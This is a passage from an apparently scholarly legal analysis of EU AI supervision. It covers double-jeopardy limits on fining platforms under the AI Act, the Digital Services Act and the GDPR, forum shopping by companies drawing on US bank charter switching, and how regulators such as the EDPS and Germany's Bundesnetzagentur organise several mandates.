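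*Nordzucker* shows how narrow that can be. Two German sugar producers, Nordzucker and Südzucker, had agreed to stay out of each other's sales areas. In 2006 their sales directors also discussed the Austrian market by phone. The German competition authority mentioned the call in its final decision, which fined Südzucker €195.5 million, and Austria's authority then relied on the call in its own case. According to the Court's press release, *Duplication of proceedings and penalties of a criminal nature in competition law* (2022), Austria may go ahead unless the German decision was based on a finding about the Austrian market. Dobosz (2022), in *The Housekeeping of the Court of Justice*, points out that the German authority had calculated its fine only from German sales.

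The Commission supervises platforms and their AI systems for the whole EU, so it can't divide its cases by country in this way, but it can divide them by period. The AI Act's ban on sexual deepfakes did not yet apply in January, so a Digital Services Act fine for images Grok made then would concern different facts from an AI Act fine for images made this month.

### When a second fine is still lawful

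Even if the facts are the same, a second set of proceedings is lawful if it meets these conditions:

- The two laws pursue different legitimate aims, and the proceedings deal with different aspects of the conduct.
- Clear and precise rules let the company predict which conduct could lead to two proceedings, and that the authorities will coordinate.
- The authorities did coordinate, and acted reasonably close together in time.
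- The penalties taken together correspond to the seriousness of the offences.

The Court left the final decision on bpost to the judges in Brussels, but it strongly hinted that opening up the postal market and protecting competition were different aims, and that a Belgian law on cooperation between the authorities would be a suitable framework for coordination. It also suggested that a gap of 17 months between the decisions was acceptable for a complicated competition case, and that the second fine was not disproportionate merely because it was larger.

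Coordination between authorities does not justify a second case over the same conduct if both cases have the same aim. In the sugar case, the German and Austrian authorities were both enforcing the EU ban on cartels, so if the German decision had covered Austria, the Austrian case would have had to stop. This would have applied even to Nordzucker, which had reported the cartel and could expect only a finding against it, without a fine.

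Van Cleynenbreugel (2022), in *BPost and Nordzucker*, is uneasy that the Court treats coordination between authorities as a reason to allow double proceedings, when other scholars had argued that authorities able to exchange information should use it to avoid them. He expects that more authorities will now bring second cases. Dobosz thinks less has changed than it seems, because the old question about legal interests has returned as a question about aims. Both are probably right, but the new test is still better for companies. An authority used to win by showing that its law protected a different interest, but now it also has to show that it coordinated and kept the total penalty proportionate.

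### Is the test easier when one body runs both cases?

A single regulator can coordinate two investigations much more easily than two regulators can. It can plan them together, decide them in the same month and take the first fine into account when setting the second. But a court will want evidence that it did so, and two units that keep separate files may leave less evidence than two authorities that had to write to each other.

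A Bulgarian case shows the risk of penalising the same conduct twice. A shop run by MV-98 sold a pack of cigarettes worth about €2.60 without registering the sale. The tax authorities imposed a fine and also sealed the shop for 14 days (VATupdate's *Comments on ECJ C-97/21* (2023)). The Court of Justice treated the sealing as a second punishment and found the combination unlawful. The same tax administration imposed both penalties, but appeals went to different courts and no mechanism kept the total in proportion (MDDP's *CJEU restricts the possibility of being prosecuted twice for the same offence*). In July 2025 the Court decided a similar case in the same way, according to a summary by the research site Law and Pluralism.

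The Commission is better placed than the Bulgarian tax office, because the EU courts hear appeals against its fines under both laws and can change the amounts. The Bundesnetzagentur is closer to the tax office's position, because appeals against its energy decisions go to a civil court in Düsseldorf and appeals against its telecoms decisions go to an administrative court in Cologne.

A single body can also fine a company under two laws in one decision, which two separate authorities cannot do. In *PZU* (C-617/17, 2019), the Polish competition authority had fined an insurer this way under Polish and EU competition law. The Court held that this was one trial, so ne bis in idem did not apply, though the two fines together still had to be proportionate. The EDPS could probably do the same, since Article 77 of the AI Act lets its two sides exchange information. This would be awkward for the Commission,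 which must follow separate procedures under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act and may use evidence from one in the other only if the company agrees.

A single regulator finds it harder to show that its two cases have separate aims. In principle the test is the same, because the Court compares the aims of the laws, not those of the authorities. But judges also want to see that the two cases dealt with different aspects of the conduct. The Belgian postal regulator had stated that it was not applying competition law, and the competition authority did not examine discrimination. If the same officials investigate the same harm under two laws, and describe it in the same words in both decisions, the company can argue that the Commission has punished it twice for the same thing.

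The argument would have some force for sexual deepfakes. The recitals to the European Union's July 2026 amendment justify the new ban as protection for women and children from serious harm. The Digital Services Act's rules on large platforms are also meant to protect fundamental rights, and they mention gender-based violence and minors. The Commission's best answer is that the AI Act punishes whoever supplies a dangerous tool, while the Digital Services Act punishes a platform for managing its risks badly. This seems sufficient if the decisions keep to that distinction. A Digital Services Act fine for spreading the images through recommendations would be safer than one for the tool's missing safeguards, because the AI Act case also concerns those safeguards.

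The aims of data protection law and the AI Act are even closer. The legislators based some of the AI Act's limits on police use of AI, including live face recognition, on the EU treaty article about data protection. An authority that enforces both laws would struggle to name two different aims if it fined a city police force under each for the same face scans.

### How to count an earlier fine

When authorities set a fine under the AI Act, Article 99(7) requires them to consider, among other factors, whether "other authorities" have already fined the same operator under other EU or national law for the same activity or omission. The article also applies to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Read literally, it covers a fine from a national data protection authority but not the Commission's own fine under the Digital Services Act, because both fines would come from the same authority.

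Recital 32 of the July amendment closes that gap. It says that the AI Office, the national authorities and those who enforce the Digital Services Act should coordinate to respect ne bis in idem. They should take into account any fine on the same provider for the same conduct under other rules, so that the total is proportionate. The Digital Services Act has a similar recital, so the duty applies under both laws.

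Under the recitals, only fines imposed "through a final decision" count. X's fine isn't final while its court challenge is pending, so if it had concerned a deepfake tool, the AI Office would not have had to count it yet. The Office should do so anyway, because Article 99(7) doesn't require a final decision. Leaving a fine out until it is final also doesn't prevent a dispute about double punishment. When the Belgian competition authority fined bpost, the postal case was still open and became final only years later.

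No rule says how much to deduct. Suppose the Commission has fined a platform €200 million under the Digital Services Act, and the AI Office thinks the same conduct would deserve €300 million under the AI Act alone:

| Method | AI Act fine | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No deduction | €300 million | €500 million |
| Deduct half of the earlier fine | €200 million | €400 million |
| Deduct all of it | €100 million | €300 million |

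The full deduction is the safest option in court, and it makes the total equal to the heavier of the two punishments. But it means the platform pays nothing extra for breaking the Digital Services Act as well. If the two cases really concern different aspects of the conduct, a higher total is fair, and the decision should explain how the Commission arrived at it.

### A platform with a turnover of €10 billion

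Suppose a very large platform adds an AI tool that turns photographs of real people into sexual images without their consent, and launches it after 2 December 2026 without adequate safeguards. The company had a worldwide turnover of €10 billion in the previous financial year. These are the highest fines it could face:

| Breach | Ceiling | For this company |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, prohibited practice (Article 99(3)) | 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | €700 million |
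| Digital Services Act, including its risk duties (Article 74) | 6% of turnover | €600 million |
| AI Act, most other duties (Article 99(4)) | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | €300 million |
| AI Act, duties on general-purpose models (Article 101) | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | €300 million |
| AI Act, misleading information to authorities (Article 99(5)) | 1% or €7.5 million, whichever is higher | €100 million |
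| Digital Services Act, misleading information (Article 74) | 1% of income or turnover | €100 million |
| GDPR, basic principles and people's rights (Article 83) | 4% or €20 million, whichever is higher | €400 million |

For the tool itself, the Commission could in theory impose fines of €700 million and €600 million, together 13 per cent of turnover, and no lower combined ceiling applies. A data protection authority could add up to €400 million, because photographs of identifiable people are personal data. Actual fines are usually far below the ceilings, and the Commission would have to take any earlier fine into account.

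The Commission can also impose daily payments under both laws to make a company obey an order or hand over information. The limit is 5 per cent of average daily turnover, which is about €1.37 million a day here. These payments probably don't count as punishment, since the company can stop them by complying.

Timing is the weak point in the Commission's position. Recital 32 puts the Digital Services Act first, and cases under that Act are slow. If the AI Office waits for a fine under that Act before starting its own investigation, and then needs two years, the gap between the two decisions will be much longer than the 17 months in *bpost*. The AI Office has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine, so the limitation period would not force it to act sooner. It would do better to open its case early and run it alongside the Digital Services Act case.

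For small and medium-sized enterprises, the AI Act caps fines at the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount, so a "nudify" app with a turnover of €2 million faces at most €140,000, not €35 million. Criminal law may matter more. Recital 15 of the amendment is a reminder that member states must respect ne bis in idem if they punish the same conduct under both the AI Act and criminal law. If one man runs the app in his own name, he would face both the fine and the prosecution. If he runs it through a company, the state can fine the company and prosecute him, because they are separate legal persons. The Court accepted this in a tax case, *Orsi and Baldetti* (C-217/15, 2017).

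### What commitments do to the other case

When the AI Office makes a company's commitments binding under Article 75b of the AI Act, it declares that there are no further grounds for action. If our platform promised to block sexual images of real people and the AI Office accepted, the company would want that to end the Digital Services Act case too.

A commitment decision probably doesn't block later proceedings over the same conduct. Under *bpost*, a decision does so only if it followed an assessment of the merits, and a commitment decision doesn't establish whether the company broke the law. The AI Office may also reopen the case if the facts change, the company breaks its commitments or the information it gave was wrong. In *Gasorba* (C-547/16, 2017), a competition case, the Court similarly allowed a national court to examine agreements that the Commission had already dealt with through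 a commitment decision.

The company would cite *Gözütok and Brügge* (C-187/01, 2003), where the Court held that a settlement with a public prosecutor could prevent a second prosecution in another country. But the accused in that case had paid a sum as punishment for what they had done, whereas a platform that promises to behave better has paid nothing.

A decision that clears the company is more likely to protect it. If the AI Office finds no grounds for a decision of non-compliance, Article 75c requires it to close the case by decision. After a full investigation, such a decision looks much like an acquittal, and bpost's acquittal in the postal case led to the dispute over its second penalty. A regulator with two mandates may therefore prefer to accept commitments, or leave a weak case undecided, so that it can still pursue its other case.

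The platform could still be fined up to €600 million under the Digital Services Act after making its AI Act commitments, so it will want to settle both cases together. The Commission can do this itself, but two separate authorities would find it harder to make promises on each other's behalf.

A breach of commitments under the AI Act falls under the 3 per cent ceiling, so our platform could be fined up to €300 million, less than half the maximum for the prohibited practice itself. The AI Office can reopen the original case to apply the higher ceiling. But if a fine for the broken commitments is already final, a second fine covering the same tool over the same weeks would serve the same aim and would probably be unlawful. The AI Office should therefore decide which breach to punish before it imposes a fine.

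### An EU agency and its helpline

These are the most that the EDPS can fine an EU institution under its two laws:

| Law | Breach | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 100 | Prohibited practice | €1.5 million |
| AI Act, Article 100 | Any other breach | €750,000 |
| Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, Article 66 | Basic principles, people's rights or transfers abroad | €50,000 per breach, €500,000 a year |
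| Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, Article 66 | Organisational duties, such as security and risk assessments | €25,000 per breach, €250,000 a year |

Suppose an EU agency uses software to infer from its helpline staff's voices whether they are bored or angry. The AI Act prohibits this at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The agency also has no legal basis for processing the recordings and hasn't told its staff.

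The EDPS could fine the agency up to €1.5 million under the AI Act immediately, but could fine it under data protection law only if it ignored an order to stop. Article 66 limits the total fine for breaches arising from the same or linked processing to the maximum for the most serious one, so the missing legal basis and the failure to inform staff could together bring a fine of at most €50,000. The agency could therefore pay at most €1.55 million, about 3 per cent of it for the data protection breaches.

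For that extra €50,000, the EDPS would have to defend two proceedings with overlapping aims. It is doubtful whether the agency could rely on ne bis in idem, because the Charter mainly protects people and companies against public bodies. Article 100 also has no equivalent of the rule on counting earlier fines, although the EDPS must consider all relevant circumstances. If the EDPS still wanted both fines, it could impose the AI Act fine for the months before its order and the data protection fine for the weeks when the agency ignored that order.

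The EDPS would usually do better to fine the agency under the AI Act and use its data protection powers to ban the processing and order the recordings deleted. The deletion order helps the staff more than a second fine would, and because it isn't a punishment, the EDPS doesn't have to justify it under *bpost*.

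## Can companies choose the mandate that suits them?

A regulator with two laws can choose which one to fine under, but companies can also affect which law applies, often years earlier, when they design a product or decide who will sell it. Forum shopping means choosing the regulator, law or procedure expected to give the best treatment. A company can do this by moving to a different regulator or by steering a problem towards one of a single regulator's mandates.

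Some companies have changed their data protection regulator, though their motives are uncertain. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cases that affect several countries. The Dutch authority was investigating TikTok's treatment of children in 2020 when TikTok gave its Irish company responsibility for European users' data. The Dutch authority could then fine TikTok only for a violation that had already ended, and it left the rest to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. OpenAI made a similar move in February 2024, while Italy was investigating ChatGPT. Ireland also offers low taxes and English-speaking staff, so neither move proves that the company wanted a lenient regulator. TikTok still received large fines from the Irish authority, €345 million in 2023 and €530 million in 2025.

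Steering between one regulator's mandates is harder to observe. A platform that the Commission supervises under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act cannot switch to another regulator. It can only influence which team handles a problem and how much that team knows. Companies have also had little time to try, since the AI Act's current Article 75 is only a few months old and the high-risk duties don't apply yet.

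### Whose model, and inside whose product?

Two business decisions largely determine who supervises an AI system under the AI Act:

| | Runs on the company's own model | Runs on another company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a designated platform or search engine | AI Office | AI Office |
| Sold separately | AI Office, with four exceptions | National authorities |

A German company that sells software for ranking job applicants deals with the AI Office if it trained the underlying model itself. The Office supervises the company for the whole EU and already knows the model. It is short of staff, which might appeal to a company that wants to avoid scrutiny. But the Office can charge a company that broke the rules the full cost of supervising it, whereas national authorities can do so only if their country allows it.

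If the company rents a model, it comes under national authorities. A lenient authority at home gives it little protection from stricter ones elsewhere, because the AI Act has no lead authority like the GDPR's. Any country where the company sells the software can act. If one authority restricts the software and neither the Commission nor another authority objects within three months, the others have to follow.

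Renting has a clearer advantage for biometric systems that need an outside assessment, because the provider can then usually choose its own notified body. The provider could look for a lenient one, although it must declare in its application that it has not also applied to another notified body.

Training a large model costs far too much to do just to change regulators, but modifying one is cheaper. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company generally becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The AI Office would then probably supervise the company's products. A developer that wanted to avoid the Office could let an unrelated company build and sell the assistant, but would give up much of the profit. It can no longer avoid the Office by putting the model and the assistant into two subsidiaries.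 The old Article 75 covered only a model and system from the same provider, but in July the European Union extended it to models and systems from the same corporate group.

Placing a system inside a platform can also change its supervisor. Suppose a designated online marketplace owns a lender that uses a rented model to score customers for credit. If the lender sells its loans through a separate app, the financial supervisor enforces the AI Act. If the group builds the scoring into the marketplace, the AI Office enforces it, on the wording of Article 75(1). The financial supervisor would still enforce lending law, but under the AI Act it could only send the Office a reasoned request to act, and the Office would have four months to say whether it will.

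In return, the marketplace would have to include the scoring system in its yearly risk assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act. Most companies will put AI into their platforms to reach customers, whatever the legal consequences. Those that object to the extra obligations are more likely to challenge their designation as very large platforms. The fashion retailer Zalando argued that only customers who saw other sellers' offers should count towards the threshold. The EU's General Court rejected this in September 2025 because Zalando could not tell which customers those were.

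Companies also have some choice in how they describe a product. An AI component in a lift can make the lift's AI high-risk if the maker intends the component to prevent or reduce danger. Recital 7 of the July amendment excludes features meant only for convenience or efficiency. A manufacturer might therefore present its software as a way to shorten waiting times, which would leave the lift inspector with little to enforce under the AI Act. This won't always work, because the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people.

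### Sandboxes, consent and commitments

A company can't choose freely between the EU sandbox and the national ones, because the AI Office can admit only the systems it supervises to the EU sandbox. A start-up that wants to test its exam-grading software there would first have to build the software on its own model or get it into a designated platform.

Choosing between national sandboxes is more realistic. Every member state must have at least one by August 2027, alone or jointly with other states, and participation in one is to have the same legal effects across the EU. A company with offices in several countries could therefore apply to the sandbox with the friendliest staff or the shortest queue and still benefit from its protection against fines throughout the EU. This may do no harm if the staff are also thorough. The Commission's common rules on admission and supervision are meant to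 keep differences between sandboxes small.

Once a case is open, a platform can refuse to let the Commission use information gathered under one law to enforce the other, but this mainly delays the case. Selective consent is probably more useful to the platform. If its chatbot did well in tests on violent content and badly in tests on self-harm, the platform can release the violence results to the Commission's platform team immediately and wait for a formal request before releasing the self-harm results.

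Commitments give companies more room for tactics. Under Article 75c the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before ordering any measure, and the company can propose commitments during it. If the AI Office accepts them, a case under the Digital Services Act stays open, but it may look less urgent because the product has already changed and the platform team would be spending its time on past conduct. The company can also point out that the AI Office must reject commitments that don't ensure compliance with the AI Act, and that it accepted these. Officials with too many cases may find this persuasive, although it is no defence under another law.

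### Complainants choose too

People who complain about AI have at least as much choice as companies. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, a parent can write to the AI Office, the national coordinator for the Digital Services Act or a data protection authority. Only the data protection authority has to report back within three months, but a complaint to it has to be about personal data, which may be a small part of what went wrong.

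The Austrian privacy group noyb has chosen carefully where to file its complaints. In April 2024 it complained in Austria that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and the Austrian authority passed the case to Ireland. In March 2025 noyb supported a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. To keep this case out of Ireland, it complained in Norway and named OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish company did not make the decisions about the product.

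Choosing a mandate is easier to defend when complainants do it, since they cannot change who supervises the company in every later case. It can still distort a regulator's work. If data protection law offers the quickest remedy, people will describe accuracy or safety problems as data problems, and the regulator will record few complaints under its other law.

### State and federal bank examiners

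The United States has long let banks choose their regulator openly. A bank's charter, which is its licence to operate, determines its supervisor. The OCC supervises banks with a national charter. State banking departments supervise those with a state charter, together with the Federal Reserve if the bank joins the Federal Reserve System or the FDIC if it doesn't. Critics fear that this choice leads to what Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called a "competition in laxity" in 1974.

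Weak banks may have chosen the agency that suits them, so comparing agencies' ratings doesn't show which agency is lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by comparing the ratings that the same bank received from two regulators between 1996 and 2010. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns at most state-chartered banks, switching every 12 or 18 months. The bank doesn't choose whose turn it is, and both examiners apply the same rules and the same scale from 1 (best) to 5.

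Federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades and state examiners 38 per cent. State examiners also made 55 per cent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The two groups differed most in rating a bank's management, where examiners rely most on judgement. After federal examinations, banks held more capital and reported bad loans more openly, and their lending did not fall measurably.

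The researchers then asked why state examiners were softer and found that the local economy mattered most. When unemployment in a state was one standard deviation higher, the gap was about 50 per cent wider, presumably because state officials did not want to hurt local lending and jobs. Less training and experience also went with softer ratings. They found no support for the idea that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job there, since states whose examiners often moved into finance were stricter.

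Leniency seems to have done harm. Banks whose state ratings had been much kinder than their federal ones were more likely to get into serious trouble later, and states with a wide gap had more bank failures. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove soft ratings caused the failures. Some of their evidence also suggests that banks shopped for lenient regulators, since more banks opened in, or moved to, states with softer examiners. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings, because a growing state may attract new banks for other reasons.

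Before the rotation began, state and federal examiners were both responsible for a bank all the time. Afterwards, the bank's ratings improved compared with those of similar banks outside the scheme, and it held slightly less capital. The federal examiners were no more lenient than before, but they now examined the bank only every other time.

### Did banks gain by switching?

Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, counted 2,298 cases of banks changing their primary federal regulator between 1977 and 2003. Almost 11 per cent of banks switched at least once. A third of the switches came with a merger, which often forces two banks with different regulators to choose a single regulator, so Rosen left those switches out of the main comparison.

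He reasoned that if regulators compete by tolerating danger, banks that switch should fail more often. If competition is healthy, they should earn more without failing more. He compared each bank's profits with those of similar banks that never switched, and its failures with what its accounts had predicted at the time of the switch:

| | Switched 1977–1991 | Switched from 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in yearly return on assets, five years after the switch | No significant change | +0.21 percentage points |
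| Predicted to fail within five years | 2.99% | 0.30% |
| Actually failed within five years | 2.46% | 0.17% |

A gain of 0.21 points is large relative to the average return of about 1 per cent of assets. The differences between predicted and actual failures were small enough to be due to chance. Rosen concluded that switching helped banks, at least from 1992, and did not endanger the public.

However, his failure rate for the later period, 0.17 per cent, represents only one or two banks, and his data on failures end in 2004, before the financial crisis. Banks also added debt after they switched. If some of them took risks that were profitable in good years but caused heavy losses in a crash, a study of the 1990s would not capture those losses.

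*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) uses differences in the fees that regulators charge to separate the effect of switching from banks' reasons for doing it. Banks got better ratings after switching to either a national or a state charter, but they failed more often than other banks with the same rating. Rezende argues that regulators compete for banks by rating newcomers more favorably than similar banks they already supervise. According to Rosen, Whalen (2002) had earlier found lower returns and higher risk at banks that changed charter.

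Rosen and Rezende may both be right, because each compared banks that switched regulators with a different group of banks. Suppose a bank that deserves a rating of 3 moves to a new regulator and gets a better rating of 2. It is no more likely to fail than before, which fits Rosen's result, but it is more likely to fail than banks that earned their 2, which fits Rezende's. On that reading, switching makes a bank's rating less reliable without making the bank riskier. This matters because ratings affect what a bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches.

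### Countrywide and the Office of Thrift Supervision

Countrywide Financial was a Californian mortgage lender with $195 billion in assets. The OCC supervised its bank and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. In November 2006 Countrywide announced that it would turn the bank into a thrift, a savings institution that mostly lends for housing, and move $88.9 billion of assets to the new charter. Both the bank and the parent would then come under one small agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) reported that some people considered the OTS more tolerant.

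Countrywide said in National Mortgage News that it would grow better with "a single primary regulator". Its chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, welcomed the approval, saying it "aligns the regulatory supervision of the company with our strategic objectives", and the bank became a thrift on 12 March 2007. Agarwal and colleagues summarise other reasons given by the official inquiry into the financial crisis. The OCC had been looking harder at how Countrywide valued houses, and the Federal Reserve had criticised its option mortgages, which let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow.

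The OTS had a financial reason to accept Countrywide, a very large company, because it was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised. Rosen considers a bank regulator's power to refuse newcomers a safeguard against dangerous switches between regulators, but the OTS approved Countrywide's move within months.

By then the mortgage market was already failing, and Countrywide had made many of its worst loans under its old supervisors, so the switch can't explain most of the damage. But it does show a company leaving two regulators that were asking awkward questions. Bank of America agreed to buy the weakened company in January 2008. That September another OTS thrift, Washington Mutual, became the largest bank failure in American history, after the OTS and the FDIC had disagreed for months about how sound it was. Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Other agencies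 took over its work in July 2011, and it closed that October.

### The case for letting companies choose

Rosen attributes the higher profits to specialisation among regulators. A bank that wants to sell insurance or lend to small firms may do better with examiners who know that business. Rosen (2003), in *Is Three a Crowd?*, had already found that banks often switched regulators when they changed strategy, and that some were escaping examiners who wanted "a quiet life". Such examiners prefer simple banks that create little work and no scandals, and they discourage anything new. That preference is plausible, because supervisors get little credit when things go right.

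Agarwal and colleagues add that small banks tend to choose state charters because they cost less and the regulator is easier to reach. These are legitimate reasons, and AI companies can have similar ones. A company with a new kind of medical assistant might reasonably prefer a supervisor that understands language models to one that mostly inspects scanners.

It is hard to tell a company looking for expertise from one looking for leniency, because both make the same move and give the same explanation. Countrywide also said it wanted a regulator suited to its business, and thrifts did specialise in housing loans.

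### When the choice lies inside one body

The financial motive to compete for companies largely disappears when one body holds both mandates. Separate regulators can lose income when a company switches between them. When Chase Manhattan moved from a national to a state charter in 1995, the OCC lost fees worth 2 per cent of its budget. When its successor moved back in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27 per cent of its revenue. The EDPS charges EU agencies nothing, so neither of its units loses income if the other takes a case. The Commission charges designated platforms a yearly fee, but it divides its estimated costs among them, so it has little reason to court any one platform.

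The findings about examiners carry over better. State and federal bank examiners differed in how strictly they applied identical rules, partly because some had less training. The EDPS is still building its AI team. If that team misses problems, Frontex would benefit from presenting a fault in its cameras as a technical matter for the AI unit. Outsiders would find this harder to detect than in American banking, because the two units apply different laws and could reach different conclusions without either being lenient.

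Banks also prepared for strict federal examiners by adjusting their reported profits and bad loans, starting about two quarters before the examiners were due. A platform knows when its yearly risk report is due and could adjust its chatbot beforehand in the same way.

The biggest difference is whether the company can leave. When Countrywide left, the OCC and the Federal Reserve lost their say over it. Frontex can't escape the EDPS's data protection staff by talking to the AI unit, and a single Supervisor oversees both. If the AI unit is satisfied too easily, the Supervisor can ask the data protection staff to look. A single head also helps when a company gives two accounts of itself. Suppose it tells the Commission's platform team that its chatbot is a separate product, so the platform's risk assessment needn't cover it, but tells the AI Office that the chatbot is a minor feature of the platform.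 Two unconnected agencies might each believe what they were told. One head who read both files would notice the contradiction, although the consent rule would probably let the Commission use it only as a lead.

All this depends on someone reading both files. A Commissioner with hundreds of open matters may see only a one-page summary from each team. The Commissioner may also want to avoid conflict, and then both mandates suffer at once. Separate regulators can at least challenge each other, as the FDIC did with the OTS over Washington Mutual.

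Companies also lose the option of switching regulators. A bank with an overcautious examiner can change its charter, but an AI company that thinks the Commission is wrong about its product has no other regulator to go to for the same law. It can ask the head to overrule the team, if the head is willing, or go to court, which takes years. Rosen's gains from switching came from banks that could leave their regulator, so they don't show that companies benefit from a choice between two teams within the same one.

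## How can a regulator with several mandates be organised?

A government that has to enforce a new AI law first decides whether to give the job to an existing regulator. If it does, someone must decide how separate to keep the new work from the old. Germany and the EDPS have recently had to decide this for AI. Britain went further in 2013 and split its financial regulator in two.

### Should one body hold the mandates?

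Europe's data protection authorities argued for combining AI supervision with their own work in July 2024, two weeks before the AI Act entered into force. In a joint statement, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) recommended them as market surveillance authorities for AI systems used in policing, border control, justice and elections under Article 74(8). It also asked governments to consider them for other high-risk uses, except where the Act's default is a sector regulator, such as the financial supervisor. The Board cited their experience and independence, and said they could be a single point of contact for companies and the public. It added that they would need more staff and money.

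There is a good argument for also giving a data protection authority the AI mandate over face recognition, because it has to examine the system anyway and one team can read the vendor's documents once. The argument is weak for software that balances a power grid, which may use no personal data.

The German government considered giving the Article 74(8) systems to the federal data protection commissioner and decided against it. It gave three reasons in its bill, printed in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026):

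- If several authorities share the work, companies and public bodies may not know whom to contact.
- Different authorities may interpret the AI Act differently. Data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation.
- AI specialists are scarce, and two authorities would compete for them.

The EDPB used nearly the same arguments. Expertise, a single point of contact and scarce staff are all reasons to combine AI supervision with another mandate, but there is disagreement over which one. The Bundesnetzagentur now supervises AI alongside energy and telecoms, and the German government plans to make it the main enforcer of the EU's Data Act too.

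The government also rejected setting up one new authority for all AI, which would have taken too long, and leaving everything to the sixteen federal states (Länder), which would have produced uneven enforcement. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2024) had also warned that a new authority would be slow to start, and considered the cartel office and the federal cybersecurity office not independent enough. The digital ministry told parliament that companies keep the contacts they know (Bundesregierung, 2026).

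The argument about product regulation is sound for lifts and radio equipment but much less convincing for police software, where the hard questions are mostly about discrimination and surveillance. The Datenschutzkonferenz, the conference of German data protection authorities, argued that Article 74(8) itself ties these sensitive uses to data protection supervision.

The argument about uniform interpretation is also much weaker under the final law, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Each state names its own supervisor for the AI that its public bodies use, and the states run most of Germany's police forces, courts and schools. If a company sells the same face-matching software to the Federal Police and the Bavarian police, a different authority supervises each customer under the AI Act. Data protection authorities also supervise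 both.

Monsees and Fuß, in *The AI Act in Germany*, describe this as a compromise with states that did not want federal officials supervising their police. They still favour the Bundesnetzagentur as the central authority, but want its coordination centre to have a clearer mandate to publish common interpretations. The centre can advise other authorities and work towards common answers, but cannot impose them. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) points out that the law has no binding way to settle disagreements, whereas the GDPR lets the EDPB decide them.

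Cooperation between separate authorities also costs money. In its bill, the government estimated the cost at about €6.9 million a year, a seventh of the €49 million it expected all public authorities to spend on the law. The states bear more than €5 million of this. The federal data protection commissioner, who did not get the mandate, still needs about €0.5 million a year for cooperation.

Combining two mandates in one regulator removes the boundary between them but leaves other boundaries in place. If Germany had chosen the data protection commissioner, a police force would have had one supervisor for its face recognition, but the commissioner would have had to learn product regulation and coordinate with the product inspectors. Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur instead, which makes supervising products simpler but leaves the police with two supervisors. The better choice depends on the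 AI system, and a country can reasonably choose different regulators for cameras and lifts.

### Four designs

A body with several mandates can organise them in different ways. In a disagreement about the Frontex cameras, data protection specialists want Frontex to switch them off, while AI specialists think a software update would be enough.

| Design | Who decides | Who sees which files | Who settles the disagreement | Main cost |
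|---|---|---|---|---|
| One staff under one head | The head, advised by one team | Everyone sees everything | The team or the head, informally | Low spending, but outsiders can check very little |
| Functional separation | The head, advised by two units | Each unit sees its own and asks for the rest | The head | Some duplicate specialists, and rules to write and follow |
| Independent chamber | Chamber members, by vote | Chamber members and the staff who work for them | A vote, if the chamber holds both mandates | A secretariat and an extra layer of procedure |
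| Separate bodies | Each body for its own law | Each body sees its own, and the law allows exchange | Negotiation, unless the law lets one body overrule the other | Two managements, and companies answer to both |

### One staff under one head

A small authority may have no alternative to this design. If it employs five people who can test an AI system, separating two mandates leaves it with a team of two and a team of three, and neither can cope when someone is ill. In the camera case, one official would read the file, see both problems and recommend an answer within days. But the official may settle the conflict alone, without noticing it, and the file would then contain only the recommendation.

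Most of the Bundesnetzagentur's AI work follows this design, because the German law puts no wall between supervision, complaints, the sandbox and advice to public bodies. The government's bill estimated how much staff time some of them would take each year:

| Task | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|
| Handling complaints | 9,200 |
| Approving and supervising tests in real conditions | 9,200 |
| Running the sandbox | 5,300 |
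| Information, training and networking | 3,100 |
| Proceedings for fines | 2,700 |

The sandbox and the promotional work together take about three times as many hours as the fines. This does not prove the agency will neglect enforcement, since the table omits inspections and most cases should end without a fine. But the law reserves no hours for inspections if staff run short.

The government intends to review the whole structure within three years. In its bill, it suggests asking companies whether enforcement is friendly to innovation and authorities whether they have enough resources, but it does not suggest asking people whom an AI system has treated badly.

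### Functional separation at the EDPS

The EDPS set up its AI Unit in October 2024. Wiewiórowski told Parliament's working group that the unit is organisationally independent of the data protection staff and has its own head, Sonia Perez Romero. He moved officers there from other units and recruited new ones after Parliament helped with the budget. In the EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), he writes that the office prioritised a strict "functional separation" between its AI Act work and its data protection work.

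The EDPS has separated data protection from AI supervision, but has so far only promised to separate certification from market surveillance. Separating certification is more urgent, because it would keep examiners out of investigations into their own mistakes. Separating data protection mainly keeps one law from being absorbed into the other, and the two sets of specialists gain a lot from talking to each other. The delay is understandable, since the EDPS has nothing to certify until the high-risk duties apply.

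The EDPS should not wait until December 2027. It needs to know now which of its officials have advised which agencies. Because Article 31 restricts consultancy by examiners, officials who help an agency improve a biometric system in the sandbox pilot should not certify that system later. Officials who certify a system should not investigate it either. If the EDPS had ten people able to test face recognition, it might need three for the sandbox, three for certification and four for investigations, which would leave nobody to replace a colleague with a conflict of interest.

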